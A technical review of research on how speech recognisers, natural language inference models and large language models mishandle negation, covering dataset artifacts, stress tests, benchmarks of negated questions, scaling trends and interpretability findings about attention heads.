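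When a recogniser drops a word, the next word sometimes gets a lower score. Suppose that after "I" the recogniser gives "see" a probability of 0.55 and "don't" a probability of 0.40. It outputs "see" with a middling score. A doctor who saw that score would wonder whether "see" was the right word, but would probably not suspect that a word was missing before it. If noise covers the "don't" more thoroughly, "see" may get 0.95, and the score no longer gives any sign of the deletion.

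A detector therefore has to examine the gaps between words. A developer could train a second model on transcripts with known deletions to estimate how likely it is that a word is missing from each gap. Timing would help, since a gap of a third of a second between "I" and "see" could contain "don't", although it could also be a pause. It is harder to flag only the deletions that matter. Many deleted words are fillers or repetitions, so a detector could be right nearly every time and still waste the doctor's attention.

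A narrower test would have the recogniser score a minimal pair, such as "I see a rash" and "I don't see a rash", against the same audio. If the first came out only twice as probable as the second, and the probabilities were accurate, there would be a one-in-three chance that the patient had denied the rash. The scribe could then flag the finding instead of recording it. Only sentences that support a claim in the note would need this comparison, which would keep the computation and the number of alarms manageable. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Ellis and colleagues tested such a method. It would fail if the noise had completely covered the negating word, and someone would then have to ask the patient again.

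## Inference models that take "not" as a sign of contradiction

Even when a transcript keeps a negation, the next program can still make an error by giving it the wrong weight. The best automatic measure in Ellis and colleagues' comparison used a natural language inference (NLI) model. Many such models were trained on data in which negation words were strongly associated with the answer "contradiction", and some gave that answer because of a negation word even when it was wrong.

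### How negation became a hint

The two main training sets are SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs of sentences, and MNLI, with about 430,000. For both, crowd workers read a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one definitely false. A quick way to write the third is to deny something. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the caption is about a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker's contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

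Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well such habits predicted the answer. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than always giving the most common answer. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for the most common answer, and 53.9% on MNLI, against 35.4%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with a neural network on ten datasets. It beat the most common answer on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. They also calculated how strongly each word pointed to a label:

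p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word unrelated to the label would score about 0.33 for each of the three labels. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction and "no" scored 0.84.

Negation explains only a small part of the 67%. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found it in just 1.19% of SNLI's sentences, so most of the classifier's advantage must have come from other clues. For example, workers also contradicted captions by writing that people were asleep, and they tended to make neutral hypotheses long. Negation could matter more in MNLI, where 22.63% of sentences contain it.

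The writing task seems to be the cause. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes hypotheses built from questions and their answers, in which negation words no longer signaled a lack of entailment. Deleting the suspicious examples from a finished dataset doesn't work as well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a misleading sign that a pair is not a contradiction.

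Few training examples would correct a model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes an MNLI training set of 206,175 pairs in which only 1,521 were entailments with a word such as "no" or "never".

### An entailment with "not" on both sides

To test negation directly, Hossain and colleagues took existing pairs and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. For one of their premises, about a building lot, the table compares the correct labels with the results of two crude strategies. The first is to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", and otherwise "entailment", because the sentences share so many words. The second is to delete every "not" before judging.

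| Premise: the lot… | Hypothesis: the lot… | Correct label | "Not" means contradiction | "Not" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| had been vacant | had been vacant | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| had not been vacant | had been vacant | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
| had been vacant | had not been vacant | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| had not been vacant | had not been vacant | entailment | contradiction | entailment |

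In the last row, the premise entails the hypothesis because both deny the same thing. The first strategy gets this wrong because it responds to the word "not" without considering its scope or whether the premise contains the same denial. Ignoring "not" happens to give the right answer here but fails in the third row, where the first strategy succeeds. In Yoon and colleagues' example, the model that answers "Madrid" behaves as if "not" were absent, while an NLI model that uses the shortcut makes the opposite error and gives the word too much influence. Each strategy gets two of the four rows right, so the average score doesn't show which one a model uses.

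A sentence pair from *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) distinguishes models that ignore "not" from models that use it as a shortcut to "contradiction". "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants. Without the negations, the first sentence would not entail the second, since the plants might be ferns. The correct answer is "entailment", but a model that ignores "not" should answer "neutral", and one that uses the shortcut should answer "contradiction".

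### What the stress tests found

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of errors by one of the best MNLI models of the time. They attributed 13% of these errors to negation words that led the model to predict "contradiction". In one case, the premise was that enthusiasm for a Broadway show was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show was "no longer enthusiastically attended".

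They then added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in a test set. The phrase is always true, so no correct label changes, but the accuracy of six models fell by about 23 points on average. This drop doesn't prove that the models use the shortcut, because the additional errors were wrong "neutral" answers, and "contradiction" errors did not increase. Adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered the same models' accuracy by about 17 points, so most of the drop probably came from the irrelevant extra words.

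Better evidence comes from an experiment by Wallace and colleagues (2019), which Hossain and colleagues cite. Adding negation cues to SNLI hypotheses reduced accuracy to almost zero on pairs whose correct label was "entailment" or "neutral".

Hossain and colleagues' own pairs are more natural, since each is a grammatical sentence with an ordinary "not". They tested three widely used models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. After training on SNLI, the models correctly labelled 42% to 47% of the SNLI pairs with "not" on both sides, compared with about 90% of the original pairs. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 69.8%. After training on MNLI, they correctly labelled 64% to 65% of the corresponding MNLI pairs. The models handled negation badly, but these figures don't show which wrong answers they gave, so they could have made either error.

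The problem did not show up on the standard tests. The models did as well on the original test pairs that contained a negation as on the rest, because about half the negations in SNLI and MNLI can be deleted without changing the correct label. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

Training on the same data may also teach a model to ignore "not". Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on pairs like the one about plants and flowers. It scored 94.4% on the affirmative pairs and 2.2% on the negated ones, and they concluded that it treated both kinds alike. A model that called every negated pair a contradiction would have scored zero, so the low score alone doesn't establish this. But SNLI has only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, so BERT had little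 chance to learn what two negations do together. It could have learned the shortcut for a "not" in the hypothesis alone and still ignored a "not" that appeared in both sentences.

More training on negated pairs raised BERT's score on them to 90.0%, even though the test pairs used nouns that were not in the added training data, so BERT could evidently learn the rule. Its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed. Training helped less on text with more varied wording. When Hossain and colleagues added 70% of their negated pairs to the training data, accuracy on the remaining MNLI pairs rose only from about 64% to between 66% and 70%.

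Other test sets focus on scope. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tests negations that cover only part of a clause, as in "Not the first time that they pulled that off", where they did pull it off. *ScoNe* (2023) includes questions such as whether "we didn't eat food" follows from "we didn't eat pizza". *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and similar models did poorly on most NLI tests of negation without worked examples.

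### Training on reversed sentences

In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) tried a fix that needs no human labels. They took pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and used grammatical rules to reverse the polarity of the second. In their example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", which is reversed to "It displayed some images". The model receives the first sentence with one version of the second and learns to predict whether that version is the real continuation.

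The rules added a negation to half of the second sentences and removed one from the other half. Real and reversed continuations therefore contained negations equally often, so the model could not tell them apart by the presence of "not" alone and had to relate the negation to the sentence before it. Training only on added negations, or only on removed ones, helped less.

Rezaei and Blanco also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2 for the reversals. Both models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning, perhaps because their training discouraged false statements. The rules were right in 96 of the 100 sentences the researchers checked.

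After this extra training, the models were trained on the usual NLI datasets and tested on Hossain and colleagues' negation tests. The third dataset, RTE, has only two labels, "entailment" and "no entailment".

| Accuracy on negated pairs, before → after | RTE | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.7% → 74.5% | 44.8% → 47.4% | 63.5% → 65.0% |
| BERT-large | 53.4% → 78.9% | 50.0% → 52.7% | 67.5% → 67.7% |
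| RoBERTa-base | 58.7% → 78.7% | 55.2% → 54.6% | 67.1% → 66.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.7% → 87.2% | 56.0% → 56.5% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| Always the most common label | 78.9% | 56.5% | 39.3% |

The large gains on RTE are less impressive than they look. Hossain and colleagues found that 78.9% of the negated RTE pairs have the label "no entailment", so BERT-large only matched the score it would have got by always giving that answer. On SNLI, no model did better than always choosing the most common label. The gains on MNLI were at most 1.5 points, and RoBERTa, the stronger model, did not improve there. One possible reason is that the later training on SNLI or MNLI taught the models again to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

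The repair improved accuracy more on questions about passages containing negations, where RoBERTa-large rose from 64.9% to 68.0%. The rules covered only "not", "n't" and "never". Rezaei and Blanco tested only BERT and RoBERTa, in English, and not the larger models now used as chatbots.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Newer models have a different problem with "not". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, published in July, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". A typical premise states that someone must be at a party, and the question is whether it follows that they will probably be there. The researchers negated some questions both with a prefix ("Is it incorrect that…?" or "invalid") and with "not" ("Is it not correct that…?" or "not valid"). The correct answer is the same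 in both forms, but accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Random guessing would give 50%.

The gap was much wider for some capable models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. It answered "Yes" to 23.5% of the questions with a prefix and to 84.5% of those with "not". A model that took "not" as a sign of contradiction would presumably say "No" more often, so that shortcut doesn't explain this result.

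Ordinary usage explains the gap better, because in conversation "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" usually invites agreement, and "Yes" means that she will. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but score the question literally, so part of the gap reflects their scoring convention. The convention may not explain the whole gap, since "Is it not probable that…?" can also invite agreement, yet models answered 56.5% of those questions correctly.

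Larger models were no less sensitive to the wording. In the Qwen 3 family, the smallest model did about equally badly with both forms, while the largest scored 66.6% with the prefix and 26.3% with "not". Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. A model that reasons before answering might notice the ambiguity.

In June 2026, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether models could find the negation cue and its scope when asked directly. They gave two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, ten solved examples and then a new sentence from a collection of reviews. GPT-J-6B extracted the cue correctly in 62.0% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 64.3%, no better than a simple baseline at 64.7%, although the only cues were "not", "no" and "n't".

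The results for scope depended on how the models had to answer. Qwen3-4B got 76.0% when it copied out the words in the scope and 69.8% when it put brackets around them. It got 32.6% when it named only the last word, and zero when it marked each word with a 0 or a 1. All four formats require the same knowledge of scope, so a low score in one may reflect trouble with the format. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the results give little evidence of how those would perform.

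### Checking facts with NLI

A fact checker based on NLI treats the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Suppose a medical record states, "The patient does not have a rash". If a summary correctly repeats this, a checker that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction will wrongly flag it. If the summary instead says "The patient has a rash", it contains no negation word for the checker to flag, and it shares nearly all its words with the record. Naik and colleagues found that heavy word overlap often led models to answer "entailment". The checker could therefore reject the accurate summary and approve the false one.

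Submitting both a claim and its opposite catches only one of the two errors. A checker that ignores "not" will reveal its fault by approving both versions. One that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction will approve "has a rash" and reject "does not have a rash", which is consistent but wrong for this patient. To expose this second error, a developer must also reverse the source and see whether the verdicts change. This means testing all four combinations in the table about the vacant lot and scoring each separately.

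Asking a chatbot whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it avoids the ambiguous "Is it not correct that…?". The claim itself may still contain a "not", so the four-way test is still necessary.

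## Questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?"

A chatbot asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" has to produce an answer, whereas an NLI model only has to label a pair of sentences. The chatbot fails if it answers "Madrid", which is the answer to the question without the "not".

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published a benchmark of 105,048 question pairs to measure how often this happens. Each pair has an ordinary question and a version with one of four negations, such as "not" or "never". The questions come from six existing datasets: two about facts such as capitals and occupations, two about invented people described in an accompanying text, and two about pictures. The table gives results for the half of the pairs set aside for testing. The last two columns cover only questions whose ordinary version the model answered correctly.

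| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Answer changed under negation | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% |

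Llama and OLMo were tested on text alone, so their figures cover only four datasets, which were harder for most models. On those four, Gemma 3 27B repeated its answer 43.5% of the time.

The three versions of Google's Gemma 3 give the cleanest test of scale because they belong to one family. The share of repeated answers fell from 60.9% for the model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 37.4% for the one with 27 billion. On five of the six datasets, it fell with each increase in size. On the sixth, which asks about family relations among invented people, the 12B model did worse than the 4B model, and the 27B model did better than both.

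Across model families, size did not reliably predict how often a model repeated itself. Qwen3.5 9B repeated itself less often than the larger Gemma 3 12B, and both commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, repeated themselves more often than Gemma 3 27B.

Some of Gemma's improvement may come from a change in the questions. The researchers scored each model only on the questions it got right, and the larger models got more right. The additional questions are presumably harder ones that the models answered with less confidence, and less confident answers were easier to change.

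### Confident answers and favourite answers

In the six open models, the higher the probability a model gave its original answer, the more often, on average, it repeated that answer when the question was negated, though the strength of this link varied between models. Yoon and colleagues attribute the link to an internal signal that suppresses the original answer but can be too weak to overturn one to which the model gives a high probability.

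The models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that usually names Paris when asked which city is not a country's capital will be right about Spain but wrong about France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its original answer differed from its favourite, and in 34.2% when the two were the same. A gap in this direction appeared in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset. Part of this gap is circular, because the researchers identified each favourite from the model's answers to the negated questions, so an answer that a model often repeats is more likely to count as its favourite.

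### What a repeated answer means

Few people would seriously ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Someone who found the question in an email might assume the "not" was left over from an earlier draft and reply "Madrid". A model trained on human writing might do the same. In that case, it would have registered the negation but treated it as a mistake, which is different from ignoring it. Many users would not consider this a fault.

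Other questions in the benchmark are odder, such as "What is by no means the capital of India?" Yoon and colleagues did not give the questions to people to answer, so nobody knows how often a person would say "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" They did have GPT-5.6 Luna review 126,756 candidate pairs, and it rejected 17%, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. But it was told to judge grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility". Three of the researchers then checked 240 examples by the same criteria. They were unanimous about grammar and clarity in about 99% of cases, and about whether the negation covered the whole original question in 77%.

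The scoring is more reliable. Luna also judged whether a model's two answers were the same, and its verdict matched the researchers' majority verdict in 98% of cases in a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers. Luna was one of the eight models tested, so it also judged its own answers, but its middling result does not suggest that it favoured them.

A more serious gap is that Yoon and colleagues do not report what instructions the models received with each question, or whether the two commercial models could reason before answering. A model that must reply immediately in a word or two cannot work through the question or ask whether the "not" was intended.

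A changed answer can also be wrong if the question has several true answers. Suppose a man is both a footballer and a coach. If a model gives his occupation as "footballer" and then answers "coach" when asked what his occupation is not, the second answer is wrong. The researchers describe removing questions with several answers from only one of the six datasets, so the share of changed answers may overstate how often the models answered negated questions correctly.

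Some evidence suggests that capable models follow ordinary usage over literal wording. On Hasan and colleagues' probability questions, the 29 models together answered 29.2% correctly when the question began "Does it not follow that…?", and between 48.8% and 58.4% with four other negated openings. Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each lost at least 60 points on that form. Like "Is it not correct that…?", it invites a "Yes" that the literal scoring often marks wrong.

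Rewording the questions would help to show whether a model ignored the "not" or noticed it and treated it as a mistake. "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain" is a natural request, so a model that had only been correcting a supposed mistake should have no trouble with it. A note saying that the wording is deliberate would also help. Yoon and colleagues built a fifth version of their questions with an explicit instruction, but they left it out of the benchmark.

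### Why larger models once did worse

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2020 Ettinger, and separately Kassner and Schütze, showed that models such as BERT often filled in a blank with the same word even when "not" was added to the sentence. Researchers then asked whether larger models would still make this mistake.

At first, larger models seemed to handle negation worse. *Language models are not naysayers* gave models 3,360 negated facts to complete, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of…", and measured how much of the probability behind their top guesses fell on listed wrong answers such as "painkiller". In the GPT-Neo family, with models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the smallest did best. This is weak evidence that it handled negation better, because a model can also avoid "painkiller" by not knowing what ibuprofen is. On the study's NLI tests, size made almost no difference.

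The models made far more errors when the same study put the affirmative sentence first, as in "Baseball is a type of sport. Baseball isn't a type of…", although this should have made the contrast obvious. They made these errors because they tended to repeat words they had just received.

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why larger models can do worse. Their dataset, NeQA, consists of negated questions with two answer options, such as "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of?" with "speed" and "force". They split the task into two skills, answering the ordinary question and telling a negated question from an ordinary one. The first skill improved steadily with model size, while the second stayed poor up to a certain size and then improved quickly.

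A simplified version of the argument shows how the two combine. Let a be the probability that a model knows the answer to the ordinary question, and u the probability that it registers the negation and switches to the other option. If the two are independent:

Accuracy on the negated question = a × u + (1 − a) × (1 − u)

The second term covers a model that misses the negation but also gets the ordinary question wrong, so its two mistakes cancel out. A small model with a = 0.6 that never registers the negation scores 40%. A larger one with a = 0.8 that also never registers it scores only 20%, because it more often gives the correct answer to the ordinary question, which is wrong here. As long as u is below one half, raising a lowers the score. If a still larger model reaches 0.9 on both a and u, it scores 82%, so accuracy plotted against model size falls and then rises in a U shape.

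This would account for a result in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), which compares how well four small open models detected hallucinations, or made-up claims, before and after researchers negated the text. On one test set, the ranking of the models reversed. Qwen3 4B went from best to worst as its F1 score fell from 82.8 to 28.2 out of 100. Llama 2 7B went from worst to best, although its score also fell, from 73.2 to 47.3. The rankings did not fully reverse on the other two test sets.

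The NeQA curves probably exaggerate how common the downward slope was. Zhang and colleagues wanted the trends to be easy to see, so they drew their 100 test questions from a group that larger models clearly answered better when the "not" was removed. If a model misses the "not", these are the questions on which its accuracy falls most as it grows.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Whether accuracy fell as models grew depended on how developers had trained them and how researchers prompted them. GPT-3, trained only to continue text, got worse at NeQA as it grew. A later series of GPT-3 models, trained further to follow instructions, got worse and then better as they grew, on the same questions with the same plain prompt. *Language models are not naysayers* likewise reports that only instruction-tuned models beat chance on its inference tests.

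A stronger prompt had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models worked examples that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose with size in all four families they tested. The prompt supplied both the examples and the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

Instruction tuning did not remove the problem. In *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction-tuned models Llama-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2 hallucinated considerably on four tasks involving negation. One task was to continue a text that started from a false premise. All three models are now several generations old.

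Hasan and colleagues tested much newer models, with as little reasoning as each allowed. On questions with an unambiguous negation such as "incorrect" or "invalid", the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, got 91.5% right. The next largest got 77.6%, the second smallest 45.8% and the smallest 67.9%. The smallest model's score is misleading because the model answered "No" to nearly all these questions, and "No" was usually correct. Larger models therefore seem to handle clear negations better, even when they don't reason first.

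The clearest results for models that do reason come from Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*. They wrote logic puzzles from rules such as "proposition e is true if proposition f is not true". Add the rule that f is true if e is not true, and there are two consistent solutions: either e is true and f false, or the other way round. Whether e holds then depends on a convention, and logicians use several:

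- The credulous convention accepts whatever is true in at least one solution, so e holds.
- The skeptical convention accepts only what is true in every solution, so e does not hold.
- The well-founded convention leaves e undetermined.
- Negation as failure treats a statement as false once every attempt to prove it has failed. Here the attempt goes round in circles and never finishes.

Each prompt told the model which convention to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 correctly. An older reasoning model, o4-mini, scored 81% under the well-founded convention and at least 98% under the others. Three open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the convention. Listing the rules in a different order, which cannot affect the solution, changed the open models' answers in more than half of cases.

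Step-by-step reasoning alone isn't enough for a high score. DeepSeek-R1 32B, one of the three open models, reasons this way but got only 31% right under the well-founded convention. Some of those errors came after it had reached the right conclusion. When the correct answer was "undetermined", its written reasoning reached that conclusion 80% of the time, but it chose the matching option only 26% of the time, partly because it reversed its conclusion and partly because it stated the answer in a form that the scoring program misread. All three models did better when asked to state the value of each proposition before answering. On a separate set of well-founded puzzles, this raised the best result from 62% to 82%.

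Claude Sonnet 5 thus made no errors on puzzles with long chains of negated rules, yet repeated its answer in two out of five cases in Yoon and colleagues' test. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is unlikely to be too hard for a model that can solve such puzzles. Two differences could explain the contrast. Nobody could take the "not" in the puzzles for a mistake, and the puzzles cannot be solved without working through the rules. Running Yoon and colleagues' questions with reasoning on and off would show how much the second difference matters.

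Double negation has had less attention, and Bao and colleagues left it out of their puzzles. In theory it should cause more flips. Suppose a model ignores each "not" independently with a probability of 10%. A sentence with one "not" then flips 10% of the time. A sentence with two flips when the model ignores exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If it ignores both, the errors cancel and the answer is right, so a model that ignored every "not" would get a perfect score on a test made up only of double negatives. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) that found open models handled prohibitions worse when the negation was compound.

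### Negation in translation

Most of this evidence is in English, but the same models can be very good at translating negation between languages. Earlier translation systems had more trouble. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) reanalysed a 2018 competition in which the best Estonian–English system had a quality score of 0.343 on sentences without negation and 0.232 on sentences with it. The system that ranked second overall ranked fourth on the sentences with negation. These scores measure the quality of the whole translation, so the gap doesn't show how many negations were lost.

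In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) counted how often six open models kept the negation when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models, tested in October 2026, had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Every model kept the negation in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English. Size made little difference because there was little left to improve. Even the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, kept the "not" in all 100 sentences in a set of short English sentences.

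Four of the six models also appear in Yoon and colleagues' table, where they repeated their answers in 47% to 71% of cases. The models evidently register the word "not", but translating a sentence only requires carrying the word over, while answering a question requires using it to rule out the most obvious reply.

The sentences were also fairly easy. Nguyen and colleagues kept only plain negations of the main verb and removed sentences with ambiguous scope, so the models might do worse on a contract or a medical leaflet. However, a simple check can reject good translations. In one set of Chinese sentences, a program that looked for negation words marked 49 English translations as failures, but 44 of them expressed the negation in another way, for example with "unclear" instead of "not clear".

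There is less evidence about reasoning in other languages. Bao and colleagues translated their puzzles into Chinese and found that the open models had the same difficulties as in English.

### Error rates and numbers of errors

Even if newer models ignore negation at a lower rate, they may not make fewer mistakes by ignoring it, partly because a model that answers more ordinary questions correctly has more correct answers to repeat. A model that wrongly gives Barcelona as the capital of Spain can repeat that answer to the negated question and be right. Gemma 3's rate of repetition fell by 39% between the 4B and 27B versions, but its accuracy on the ordinary questions rose. Multiplying average accuracy by the average repetition rate gives about 20 repeated correct answers per 100 questions for the smaller model and 17 for the larger, a fall of only about 16%. This is a rough estimate, because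 both figures vary between datasets.

The other reason is growth in use:

Errors = requests × share of requests that depend on a negation × share of those negations that the model ignores

Hasan and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone receives 2.5 billion queries a day. Suppose that one query in a thousand depends on a negation and the model ignores 4% of these. It would then make 100,000 such errors a day. If a better model halved the rate to 2% while the number of queries tripled, the total would rise to 150,000. The total falls only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than use grows.

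A doctor or a lawyer can use the error rate to judge how far to trust one answer, but a company or a regulator also has to plan for the total number of errors.

No benchmark supplies the numbers needed to calculate that total for real use. The questions that produced repetition rates of 37% to 71% and the puzzles that produced perfect scores are both rare in practice. A developer could get a better estimate by randomly sampling real requests that contain a negation and having people judge whether each response is consistent with it.

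## Why a model completes "an animal that cannot fly" with "bird"

A language model can respond to a "not" internally and still give the answer that the "not" rules out. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had six open models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each and paired every negated prompt with an affirmative version, making 648 minimal pairs. Given one right and one wrong answer, such as "dog" and "frog", the models favoured the right one for 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. One model produced "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet the negation shifted the models' scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

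### Accuracy and sensitivity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the model gives it e^d times the probability. Zhou and colleagues write the logit of answer a after prompt P as ℓ_P(a), and define the logit difference between two answers as:

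Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b)

Suppose a model computes these invented logits:

| Prompt | Logit of "bird" | Logit of "dog" | Δ(P; dog, bird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can fly is a | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 10 | 9 | −1 |

After the affirmative prompt, "bird" is e⁵ (about 148) times as probable as "dog". After the negated prompt, it is only e¹ (about 2.7) times as probable. The negation makes "dog" about 55 times more likely relative to "bird", but the model still answers "bird".

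Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher logit after the negated prompt, so that Δ is above zero. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which Δ is higher after the negated prompt than after the affirmative one. The example counts toward sensitivity but not accuracy, because Δ rises from −5 after the affirmative prompt to −1 after the negated one but stays below zero.

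Sensitivity is the far easier test, since even a shift from −5 to −4.99 would pass. A score of 95% therefore means that the "not" has an effect, but not that the model nearly always handles negation well. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with randomly chosen words, the average shift was smaller than the real one in all 500 repetitions.

Accuracy on the negated prompts was still only 53% to 64% when each prompt had several right and wrong answers, so using just one of each did not cause the low accuracy.

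### From "not" to an answer

These models process text in a stack of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. At every token, each layer updates a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed there so far. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, each giving more weight to some tokens than others. Its neurons then transform the numbers at each token separately. The model computes the next token's logits from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, so a "not" can change the answer only if attention heads carry its effect there.

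A model can recall many facts mostly by adding up the support that each word gives to possible answers. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", both "Colosseum" and "country" raise the score of "Italy". But "not" can apply to anything, so it can't support a particular answer until the model combines it with the words that follow.

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model could process a phrase like "not an amphibian". In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it forms a separate representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of animals such as mammals. They found evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

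In Llama's first few layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could identify negated prompts almost perfectly from the model's activations at the end of that phrase.

Around layer 14, other heads carry the result to the last token. When the researchers disabled these heads, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. They also converted the heads' output directly into scores for words. For "not gas" the highest-scoring words included "solid", for "not in Asia" they included "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". None of these words is in the prompt, which suggests that the model constructs a meaning for the negated phrase. The same layers also lowered the scores of words for what was negated, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe.

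Neurons in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the general idea into specific answers. One group of neurons that was active for "not in Asia" raised the scores of "England", "London" and "USA".

Zhou and colleagues concluded that construction plays the larger part. They had a language model examine the ten highest-scoring words in each of several middle layers, and in over 80% of prompts it found a word related to the opposite of the negated phrase. Among the lowest-scoring words, it found one related to the phrase itself in over 30% of prompts. These percentages probably overstate the evidence for the mechanism, because one match in any layer was enough and some matches were loose, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable". The researchers also don't report how often the same procedure would find a match by chance. Stronger evidence is that the matches peaked at layer 14, where disabling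 the heads did the most damage.

### Heads that promote the associated word

Later heads partly undo this by raising the score of the word associated with the rest of the prompt, such as "bird" after "fly". Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads.

To test whether these heads cause the errors, the researchers disabled all attention heads from a chosen layer onwards. A disabled head could draw information only from the current token and the marker at the start of the text, not from other words. The change is fairly mild, because the heads already gave those two tokens 64% to 80% of their attention on average. The researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model.

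| Model | Sensitivity | Negated prompts correct | Correct with later heads disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 95.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 97.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

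Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to its usual level, so the intervention did not simply reverse every answer. The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best layer and measured the gains on the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so shortcut heads in the later layers explain only part of the problem.

In Llama, disabling heads a few layers at a time showed that the harmful ones were concentrated around layer 17. Disabling heads in much later layers made little difference.

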